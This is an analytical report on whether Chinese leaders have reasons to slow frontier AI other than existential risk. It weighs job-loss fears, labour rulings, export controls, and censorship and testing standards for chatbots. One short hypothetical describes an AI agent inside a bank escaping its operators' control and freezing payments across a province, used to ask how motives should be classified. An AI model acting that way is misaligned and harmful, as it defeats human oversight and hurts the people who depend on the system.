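# Does China have reasons of its own to slow frontier AI, apart from existential risk?

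## What would it mean for China to slow frontier AI, and which reasons count?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training stronger ones. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work, with the Chinese companies some months behind. Some researchers, and by 2026 the heads of some American AI companies, have argued for slowing that work. Many of them fear that AI could escape human control and, at the extreme, cause human extinction, which is known as existential risk. The Chinese Communist Party has other worries about AI. It might put people out of work, carry information past the censors, loosen the Party's hold on power, or leave China stuck behind the United States. Whether any of these worries gives Beijing a reason to slow frontier AI does not depend on whether Beijing believes in the extinction risk.

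Whether China has its own reasons to slow down matters because the United States may not be able to slow for long alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. On this view, a long slowdown requires China to slow down too. If ordinary interests are enough to persuade Beijing, an agreement doesn't have to wait until Chinese leaders fear catastrophe.

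Some people doubt the premise. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably keep its lead. That may be right for a slowdown of months, but one that lasted for years could use up any lead, and China's choices would then matter again.

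### Four things called slowing

"Slowing AI" can mean four different policies, and evidence that China has adopted one of them is weak evidence that it would adopt another.

The mildest form of slowdown is delaying the deployment of AI that already exists. China has done this at least twice with driverless taxis. In 2024 people in Wuhan protested against Apollo Go, the search company Baidu's robotaxi service, because they feared for taxi drivers' jobs. Regulators froze approvals for several months to calm the protesters, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. On 31 March 2026 more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in the city's streets, and regulators again stopped issuing new licences, this time mainly over safety. The authorities had lifted the suspension by July (San Vicente 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des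 robotaxis*). Neither freeze limited the training of more capable general-purpose models.

Restricting release is different: a company trains a model but may not hand it to everyone. Many leading Chinese AI companies publish their models' trained parameters, the "weights", so that anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described talks between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, unreleased ones among them. A draft rule followed on 16 October. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a company would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that crosses any one of these lines:

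- at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

The comment period ran to 15 November. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin dated 20 November, described the licensing rules as still a proposal, with only an interim duty to register exports in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the better-known start-ups, had registered by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app.

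The 10²⁶ threshold does not cap training, because a company could train a model far beyond it and sell the result at home. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2×10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, though the separate parameter threshold does cover four Chinese models. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who gave national security and preventing the outflow of core technology as the reasons for the controls. Those are reasons to guard a lead, and they are compatible with training as fast as possible. The controls might slow training indirectly if companies that lose foreign users have less money for it, but that is a guess.

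When people worried about catastrophe ask for a slowdown, they often mean limiting the training of stronger models. Such a limit restricts what goes into training, such as chips, or the use of AI to automate AI research. China offers no clear example, but it would be showing unilateral restraint if the State Council, its cabinet, barred companies from any training run above 10²⁶ operations until a state laboratory had tested their previous model, whatever American companies were doing. Chinese companies already train with fewer chips than they would like, and the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, suggested in 2025 that the shortage might delay DeepSeek's next model. US export controls did much to cause that shortage, so it is not evidence of what Beijing wants.

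The remaining policy is a mutual slowdown, in which China accepts limits jointly with others. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Both are ways to communicate, and neither limits AI development. By December their status was unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. A joint limit would need both governments to agree on a cap, such as a maximum size of training run, and on a way to check each other's data centres.

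A government can sensibly refuse to slow down alone and still accept a joint limit, because the main drawback of slowing alone is that the rival pulls ahead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry gave a hostile reply to Amodei's essay, which had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Rejecting that package is little evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer on other terms, and no evidence of its policy on robotaxis.

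### Which motives count

A motive counts if it would still give Beijing a reason to slow down if everyone knew that AI could never wipe out humanity or take permanent control of it. Fear of mass unemployment counts, as do the wish to keep censorship working, the Party's concern for its own survival, and its calculations about the rivalry with the United States. Fear of extinction does not count, even though some people in China sincerely hold it.

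The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a group of scientists and policy experts, several of whom seem truly concerned about catastrophic risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest think the government probably backs it mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions of AI. Concern about existential risk, which this report excludes, can thus support the same institution as an ordinary motive, so the test applies to motives and not to institutions or policies.

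An AI accident that threatens the Party but not humanity is hard to classify. Suppose an AI agent inside a large bank escapes its operators' control and freezes payments across a province for a week, bringing angry crowds onto the streets. This might threaten local Party leaders, but it wouldn't threaten humanity. Safety researchers would still call it a loss of control, the same term they use for extinction scenarios, so the technical cause can't determine whether fear of such an accident is an ordinary motive. It counts as one if leaders fear harm to Party rule or to order in China, but not if they fear harm to humanity as a whole.

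Official statements often don't make clear whether the motive is existential risk or something more ordinary. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), defended the October draft by citing possible attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, which is plainly an ordinary motive. In the same statement, the spokesperson spoke of ensuring "that AI remains under human control", which could be either. Xi warned a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. The Carnegie Endowment takes this as a sign of growing concern about frontier AI safety, though on its face the phrase could just as well refer to unemployment. Statements that name no harm are weak evidence for either motive.

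### Who decides

Xi and the Politburo set the priorities. The State Council turns them into plans such as AI Plus, its August 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy and society. Below it, ministries compete to lead on AI policy, and each has its own concerns.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began by managing internet content and became the main regulator of AI, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes in 2023. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that companies saw it as the "bad cop" of technology policy for most of the past decade. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China's leaders decided they could not leave AI mainly to a regulator focused on control. They asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's chief economic planner, to coordinate AI policy and balance control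 against development. Sheehan dates this to 2023 or 2024 and is unsure whether the NDRC does the job itself or leads a committee that does. The NDRC was the second of seven bodies to sign the generative AI rules of July 2023, after the CAC, and the Carnegie Endowment treats that order as a measure of bureaucratic rank.

The two agencies have since partly swapped roles. The CAC has reportedly become more accommodating to companies, while the NDRC, according to accounts that Sheehan hedges heavily, has begun to worry about jobs.

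Local governments have mostly pushed for speed. After the national AI plan of 2017, provinces and cities used research parks and subsidies to compete for companies, and many have since rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. They can also be controlling. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screen investors before they can meet the company's leaders, and have told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. These controls keep DeepSeek's research in China and aren't intended to slow it.

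The companies include large groups such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They have some influence over the rules they face. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that would have held all training data and output to a standard of "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" that no company could have met. Scholars objected in public, Baidu and others lobbied in private, and the final version was much softer.

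### Control and growth since 2017

Chinese officials say the state gives "equal importance" to development and security, and the 2023 generative AI rules include this among their general principles. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the principle can cover leaked state secrets, forbidden content and misbehaving models. It does not set a priority when development and security conflict, so officials can cite it to support either tighter rules or growth.

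Some go further and argue that security itself depends on development. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of the 2023 rules "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles. On that reading, slowness is itself a danger, and the formula pairing development with security lends very little support to slowing anything. Only the government's actions show which of the two weighed more in a given year.

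The Carnegie Endowment divides China's AI policy from 2017 to mid-2025 into four periods. It attributes the shifts between them to how confident China's leaders feel about the country's technology and how well the economy is growing. Leaders tighten control when they feel strong, but when they feel vulnerable they loosen it and look to technology for growth.

| Period | Technological confidence | Economy | Policy towards AI |
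|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020: loose | China sees itself as catching up | Growth around 6.5% a year | National AI plan, heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022: crackdown | High, after successes in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | CAC rules on algorithms and deepfakes; fines and investigations of technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025: catch-up | Low, after ChatGPT and US chip controls | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softened generative AI rules, a larger role for the NDRC, a general AI law put off |
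| Since early 2025: crossroads | High, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak; venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Labelling rules and closer oversight of DeepSeek, alongside a push for adoption |

In the last period, growth and confidence point in opposite directions, for the first time since 2017 according to the Carnegie Endowment. Its own account of the earliest period doesn't fit that claim well, because growth was strong then but China thought of itself as behind. Policy stayed loose in that period, which suggests that confidence matters more than growth, though four periods are thin evidence. If so, control should have tightened after 2025 despite the weak economy. The export draft of October 2026 fits that prediction. The robotaxi permits, which were back within months, fit it less well, and China still had no comprehensive AI law in December 2026.

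"Control" in this scheme also means something narrower than slowing frontier AI. The crackdown was expensive for technology companies, but its AI rules covered what algorithms showed people and how companies labelled synthetic media. The Carnegie Endowment records no limit in any of the four periods on how strong a model a company could train. If it is right that China's leaders loosen the rules when they feel behind, American efforts to widen the lead would encourage looser rules in China, an effect that Amodei's argument leaves out.

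## Does fear of job losses give Beijing a reason to slow AI?

Before 2024 Chinese officials showed little concern that AI might put people out of work. Regulators then held back robotaxis in Wuhan, and labour officials in Beijing made it harder for companies to dismiss people whose work AI could do. By October 2026 the State Council had issued national guidelines on AI and employment, which call for caution in industries with many workers. These measures slowed the use of AI but not the training of stronger models, and fear of job losses may never slow training on its own.

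### From lost jobs to lost legitimacy

The fear is that companies will use AI for work that people used to do, leaving some workers without jobs and some young people unable to find a first one. Enough of them would become angry to protest together, online or in the street. The protests and the hardship behind them would then damage the Party's claim to rule, which depends heavily on rising living standards. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, calls this "performance legitimacy", a tacit bargain in which citizens accept one-party rule in return for better lives. The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), also links employment to the country's lasting stability and treats preventing large-scale unemployment as a minimum requirement for policy.

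The first link, from AI to unemployment, is hard to find in the statistics. In August 2025 urban unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached 18.9%, the highest since statisticians began excluding students in December 2023. It fell to 16.9% by March 2026 but was back at 18.9% in August, according to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026). By October it was down to 17.2%, according to *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

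Youth unemployment rises every summer when graduates start looking for work, about 12.7 million of them in 2026, so each month should be compared with the same month a year earlier. On that basis, the rate was unchanged in August and 0.3 percentage points higher in September. Overall urban unemployment averaged 5.2% over the first ten months, the same as in 2025. If AI is destroying jobs on a large scale in China, these figures don't show it. Scanlon also points to weak hiring by private companies and the property slump, and considers the cause unclear. Youth unemployment was high for other reasons, which makes officials nervous about anything that might add to it.

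Whether unemployment would lead to protest is also uncertain. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the Party has dismantled the independent organisations, including labour groups, that could turn private complaints into public pressure. Officials in Beijing can therefore ignore more discontent than an elected government could. In a KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, though Wang warns that censorship makes such enthusiasm hard to take at face value.

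Chinese officials do pay attention to some public anger. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, observes that a government with tight censorship also becomes very attentive to what makes people angry online, and that collective action over economic harm particularly worries the Party. Scanlon cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of queries, compared with 22% in the United States. Answering a query is much easier than changing a policy, so these results are better evidence of attentiveness than of willingness to change course.

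Economic hardship does not always weaken the Party's legitimacy. State-owned companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, and the Party stayed in power. Income per person grew about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, so most people who went through that upheaval ended up much better off. Sheehan thinks leaders were slow to worry about AI because this experience led them to expect that growth would absorb the job losses again. But since the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, many young people have struggled to find work and many workers have had their pay cut, so a wave of layoffs would be more dangerous now than in a boom. A weak economy strengthens the case for speed as well as for caution, however, because it also makes Beijing want the growth that AI promises.

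Two small surveys suggest that Chinese policy experts became more worried about AI causing job losses. Sheehan asked roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese government regulation and company policy to rank seven AI risks by their level of concern over the coming decade. They ranked job losses sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, close behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five risks.

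With so few participants, a different guest list or a few changes of mind could explain much of that shift. Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific" and notes that participants may not have revealed their real views. The rankings also don't show what anyone would give up to protect jobs, and someone could rank unemployment near the top and still want China to train the world's strongest models. The surveys deserve some weight only because official documents shifted in the same direction over those two years.

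### The Wuhan robotaxis

In 2024 Baidu was expanding its Apollo Go robotaxi service in Wuhan, where taxi drivers had already lost income to ride-hailing apps. In late June a local taxi company published a letter about its shrinking margins and its drivers' falling pay. Most of the letter was about the apps, but readers focused on the passages about robotaxis. The company accused technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese metaphor for taking away someone's livelihood, and complained that technology was leaving people at the bottom without enough to eat.

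A couple of weeks later, an Apollo Go car hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who wasn't seriously hurt. Opinion on the accident was divided, but the argument about livelihoods kept growing until it was among the top trending topics on Chinese social media. Scanlon adds that taxi drivers petitioned the city to restrict the service. The freeze on approvals that followed in the second half of 2024 covered both new Apollo Go vehicles and expansion into more cities.

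A contact told Sheehan that drivers had organised a "strike" against the robotaxis, repeatedly hailing them and cancelling at the last minute until the system could hardly function. Sheehan searched for a record of this and found none. Censors may have removed the evidence, or the strike may be only a rumour. He gives it some credence because an online row about one city's taxis seems too small to have changed official thinking by itself.

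Several influential people in Chinese AI policy told him independently that events in Wuhan persuaded officials to take seriously both the loss of jobs to AI and the public's fear of losing them. This is the best evidence that automation leads to political pressure in China, because officials gave way to job fears before robotaxis had caused mass unemployment. The concession was small, though. Baidu had to wait a few months, and the government did not abandon driverless cars.

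Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, may be a second case. An industry representative in Beijing told Scanlon in November 2025 that the company had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the jobs of Meituan's millions of couriers. This account comes from one anonymous source, and Meituan might also have held back the vehicles because they cost too much or don't work well enough.

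### The ruling on dismissals

Wuhan's regulators could slow robotaxis by refusing permits, but a company needs no permit to replace a clerk with software, so labour law matters more for office jobs. A Beijing company dismissed an employee, named only as Liu, after automating the job, and Liu won a case against it in 2025.

China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract after a material change in the "objective circumstances" on which the contract was based. The company's case depended on whether the arrival of AI was such a change. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, which Sheehan quotes, explains why it was not. The change must be unforeseeable and outside both parties' control, whereas a company chooses to adopt AI and should bear the risks. According to Scanlon, an employer must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

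Scanlon describes the decision as a court ruling, while Sheehan describes it as an arbitration award. Labour disputes in China normally go to arbitration first and reach a court only if someone contests the result, so the case could have gone through both. The famous decision seems more likely to be the arbitration award, because Beijing's labour bureau publicised it and such bureaus oversee arbitration. Wang, writing in June 2026, also mentions a recent court ruling against a dismissal over AI but doesn't name the case, so this may be the same decision or a different one.

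The bureau published Liu's case as a "model case", which signals to others how to decide similar disputes. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see this approach as a temporary way to slow the transition. But a company that is not allowed to dismiss its clerks can still stop hiring new ones and let AI take over as the current ones leave. The ruling therefore protects people who already have jobs but does little for graduates, whose unemployment rate alarms officials most.

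Graduates may also be the group most exposed to AI. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer points out that AI could transform a whole field before a student who starts university at 18 graduates at 22. He argues that faster adoption would bring such disruption sooner, so a successful AI policy could cause more unrest than a failed one.

### What the government has told officials and companies to do

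The AI Plus plan of August 2025 set a target of 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027, but it also told officials to strengthen "employment risk assessments" for AI applications and to steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. Sheehan at first thought the phrase about assessments was empty. A couple of months later, a standards group finalised a national standard that included guidance on carrying out these assessments for generative AI. The guidance is general and voluntary, but Chinese rules often start that way. For example, a 2021 regulation introduced a duty to label AI-generated content. Officials barely enforced the regulation, but over the next four years regulators made the duty precise.

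Official language about jobs also became blunter. In September 2025, the second edition of China's AI Safety and Governance Framework, an official catalogue of risks, warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The first edition, a year earlier, had said only that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment".

In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs, Xinhua reported in *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). In March the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) required officials to "comprehensively address" the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment. In the summer the ministry and three other bodies published a plan that called for a system to assess AI's effect on jobs. But as 經濟通 describes it in *內地擬五年內分三階段推進「人工智能+人社」應用發展* (2026), most of that plan is about using AI in the ministry's own field,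 with around 20 applications due in 2026.

The promised document came from the State Council's General Office, which outranks the ministry. It issued the guidelines on 16 October and published them a week later. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) and the Chinese text, which 凤凰网 printed in *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), include these measures:

- Officials should introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers.
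- In labour-intensive industries, they should carefully manage the scope, intensity and pace of its use.
- When they review AI projects in fields that require market-access approval, they should assess the risk to jobs if that risk is large.
- Companies should explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers before a large rollout and help them move to other work.

The State Council also added AI to the dangers covered by its existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*. Officials must therefore prepare emergency plans for it.

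Most of these measures would do little to slow AI. The State Council encourages companies to try the buffer period but does not require it. It does require reviewers to carry out the job-risk assessment, but it asks departments to help the affected workers and doesn't tell them to reject the project. In the same guidelines, it orders officials to press on with AI Plus and to support AI companies through the state's venture capital and AI investment funds. Beijing would be unlikely to use its jobs policy to finance companies that might build powerful models if it wanted fewer of them.

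Tighter rules may follow. On 3 November an NDRC official promised closer monitoring of displacement and better social insurance. 联合早报's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* quotes Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit, who does not rule out official guidance on layoffs. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore told the paper that new technology destroys jobs before it creates them, and that nobody can yet say which new industries will absorb the workers. He thinks the government can do more for now by slowing the replacement of labour.

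### Why not simply pay people who lose their jobs?

A government could let companies automate quickly and compensate the workers who lose out, but Xi objects to generous welfare. In a 2021 speech and a 2022 article he warned against "welfarism", which he described as a trap that breeds idleness, and he criticised Latin American governments for making welfare too generous. Sheehan sees Xi's objection as partly a concern about governments promising more than they can afford and partly ideological, and notes that Xi could change his mind.

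Xi's view makes fear of job losses a stronger motive than it would be in a country with a generous welfare state. If the government won't pay large numbers of unemployed people, it has more reason to keep people in their jobs, and slowing automation is one way to do that.

Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, argued in February 2026 that AI would before long equal or surpass human intelligence and increasingly replace all human jobs. He proposed more social spending and suggested that Beijing explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He also wanted subsidies for work where productivity hardly rises, such as the performing arts, and for businesses with nostalgic value, such as bookshops. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai also recommends reforming household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official place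 of residence.

Scanlon takes such proposals as a sign that Chinese officials now believe AI requires a fundamental rethinking of employment policy. That is a lot to infer from the views of one prominent scholar. The October guidelines call for better social insurance and a fairer distribution of income, but they stop far short of a basic income. Cai himself sounded less sure at the 2026 Bund Summit, calling AI's effect on employment highly uncertain and urging the government to prepare before it is felt.

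Beijing also tries to manage the fear itself. In early 2026 many Chinese people rushed to try OpenClaw, an AI agent, partly for fear of being left behind. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded that technological anxiety, like AI, must be "controllable", and told online platforms to stop promoting the idea that anyone who doesn't use AI will fall behind. A People's Daily commentary in March argued that AI was not taking people's jobs. Beijing gives up much less by persuading people this way than by delaying a technology, at least while most people still have jobs.

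### From slower deployment to slower training

Neither the Wuhan freeze nor the ruling in Liu's case applied to the training of models. None of the 18 tasks in the October guidelines, as Xinhua lists them in *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (2026), limits training. Scanlon's argument is about deployment, and she leaves open whether employment fears will slow it. She doesn't claim that they will slow frontier development.

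Fear of job losses gives Beijing good reason to control how AI is used rather than how it is developed, because workers lose jobs to a model only when employers use it. Officials can restrict AI in taxis while promoting it in mines, whereas a limit on training would affect both. A limit on training would also leave existing models in place, and companies could keep replacing workers for years as they learn to use them.

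Some Chinese scholars want employment goals to shape AI from the research stage onward. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, said the October guidelines bring these goals into the whole process from research to application, according to El Balad's *قواعد جديدة تهدف إلى جعل نمو الذكاء الاصطناعي داعما لفرص العمل*, which relays a China Daily report. Cai (2025), in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, argues that law and policy should steer innovators away from aiming to replace workers. Both proposals concern what AI is for, so a company could follow them by designing a system that helps nurses rather than one that replaces clerks, and still train the most capable model it could afford.

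Obstacles to replacing workers with AI might indirectly slow frontier development by reducing developers' revenue. Suppose a company pays a clerk 100,000 yuan a year and an AI service could do the same work for 20,000. If the company can dismiss the clerk, it saves 80,000 yuan. If it has to keep the clerk and can't find other useful work for them, the service only adds 20,000 yuan to its costs, and the company probably won't buy it. If enough companies made the same decision, AI developers would have less money for chips and training.

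This could happen, but several things weaken the effect. The guidelines discourage AI only in some industries and promote it in others. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for training with income from their other businesses, so lost sales would hurt start-ups more. State funds could replace part of what the start-ups lose. Adoption was also well under way before the guidelines appeared. More than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were using AI by the end of 2025, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). We can only guess whether discouraging AI in some industries would delay even one large training run.

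Beijing would prefer to protect jobs without slowing AI. Labour law slows layoffs and retraining moves workers into new posts, while AI companies keep improving their systems. Sheehan finds this approach more sophisticated than he had expected, but he doubts that retraining will be enough and wonders how long companies can keep paying people whose work AI has taken over. A factory that keeps surplus workers may lose orders to a foreign competitor that doesn't, in which case the policy would also lead to job losses. He suggests that China's dominance of manufacturing supply chains may make it easier for its companies to keep surplus workers than it was 25 years ago.

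The policy could also fail if AI becomes too easy to install. Regulators can count robotaxis, but they can't inspect every office where a manager gives a clerk's work to an AI agent. If such agents could do most office work, officials might find it easier to control the few companies that supply the models than the millions of employers that use them. Even then, they could restrict which models those companies sell to employers in China and let training continue for science, defence and export. Fear of unemployment would give Beijing a reason to limit training only if the government doubted that it could control what happens to a model afterwards.

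## Does control of information give Beijing a reason to slow AI?

Beijing already requires companies to filter training data, test a model's answers on politically sensitive subjects and register the service with the CAC before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China. These rules have changed the answers Chinese chatbots give and led companies to close some products. They don't limit how capable a model can be, and the Party can probably keep its control of information without such a limit.

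### Why a chatbot is harder to censor than a website

A censor who objects to a web page can delete it, block its address or use software to find similar pages. These methods require text that already exists. A chatbot writes each answer on request, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce an acceptable answer one time and a forbidden one the next. Its developer can't easily delete a single fact from the model either, because training spreads what it learns across billions of parameters.

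Companies therefore censor at several points. They filter text before training, train the model to avoid certain subjects, and block some questions and answers as they come up. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the blocking. In February and March 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek's R1 model to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese. Sometimes DeepSeek's system returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

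A bad answer from a chatbot is also less dangerous to the Party than a bad post on social media. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a stray remark about Taiwan or Tiananmen doesn't spread like a viral post. If the user publishes a screenshot, the platform's censors can treat it like any other post. Carnegie suggests this may be one reason Beijing eased its rules slightly after 2023. The argument gets weaker as more people use chatbots as their main source of information, because millions could then receive the same unwelcome answer in private.

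### The 2023 measures and how they softened

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English text in AGORA), in force since 15 August 2023. Services must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance, by training it further) and report to the authorities.

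Any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. That phrase could cover almost any popular chatbot.

The CAC's draft of April 2023 was stricter in several ways:

- It required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023).
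- It gave companies three months to retrain a model so that it would not produce the same illegal content again. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) notes that the final version dropped this duty, and only a general duty to correct the model remains.
- It contained the standard of accuracy that Baidu and others lobbied against. Regulators deleted it for generated content, according to the International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services*, and the final version asks only for "effective measures" to make answers more accurate.
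- It set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 at the time.

The deleted fine was too small to matter much to a large company, and regulators can still suspend a service. The retraining deadline and accuracy standard mattered far more, because no developer can guarantee that a language model will always tell the truth or never repeat a particular mistake. Regulators gave up these demands, which would have made chatbots nearly impossible to offer, but kept the political ones.

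Registration doesn't seem to have become a bottleneck. The CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment takes the increase as a sign that officials are more confident of controlling what the models produce, but the reason may just be that companies submitted more services. The measures were in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so the monthly rate rose only from about 14 to about 20. The CAC was approving chatbots steadily while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI.

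### The tests a chatbot must pass

The measures don't explain how to check a model for forbidden content, but a national standard in force since 1 November 2025 does so in detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 "safety" risks, eight of which come under violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as breach of copyright, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

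None of the 31 is about a model escaping its operators' control. This standard supports Wang's argument that ideological control is central to what Beijing means by "AI safety", although other official documents, such as the AI Safety and Governance Framework, have a wider scope.

A company starts with the training data. Before it collects text from a source, such as a website, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't use that source. It checks again after collecting the data, and then filters everything that remains. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it every week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination.

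The company then builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it monthly. It needs two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must answer. Assessors draw samples from all of these:

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
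| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. The chatbot must answer questions on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so the company has to teach it acceptable answers as well as when to refuse.

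The 90% mark is lenient, since a model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions chosen to provoke them and still pass. But the standard applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so the company can't rely on an outside filter to pass. Filters catch some of the remaining failures when the public uses the service. The company must also screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and employ people to monitor the service.

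It is unclear how strictly companies follow all this. The test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference", and CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* expresses doubt about how far companies will follow such standards while they are rushing out new models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft this one, so they can probably meet its pass marks. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that specialised CAC teams have audited chatbots, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions, so companies have good reason to take at least that part seriously.

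The tests also don't get harder as models get stronger. The pass marks are the same for small and large models, and the standard doesn't mention training compute. A company has to repeat its safety assessment after an important upgrade, but it doesn't need permission to train a more capable model.

### The rules on AI companions

In July 2026 Beijing added rules for services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. The CAC, the NDRC and three other bodies issued them jointly. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, encourage dependency or manipulate users emotionally. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

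China's rules on AI companion bots are mostly about mental health and addiction rather than censorship. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% of whom said they did not want to talk to anyone but AI. But the rules also repeat the familiar political prohibitions, add "historical nihilism" (the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own), and require training data to conform to socialist core values. A companion that someone confides in every evening could influence their opinions more than a search engine does, so censors have some reason to worry about these products in particular.

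The rules affect release more directly than the 2023 measures do. A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. App stores must check that the provider has done this. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan even when someone comes to harm, but regulators can order a provider to stop offering the service.

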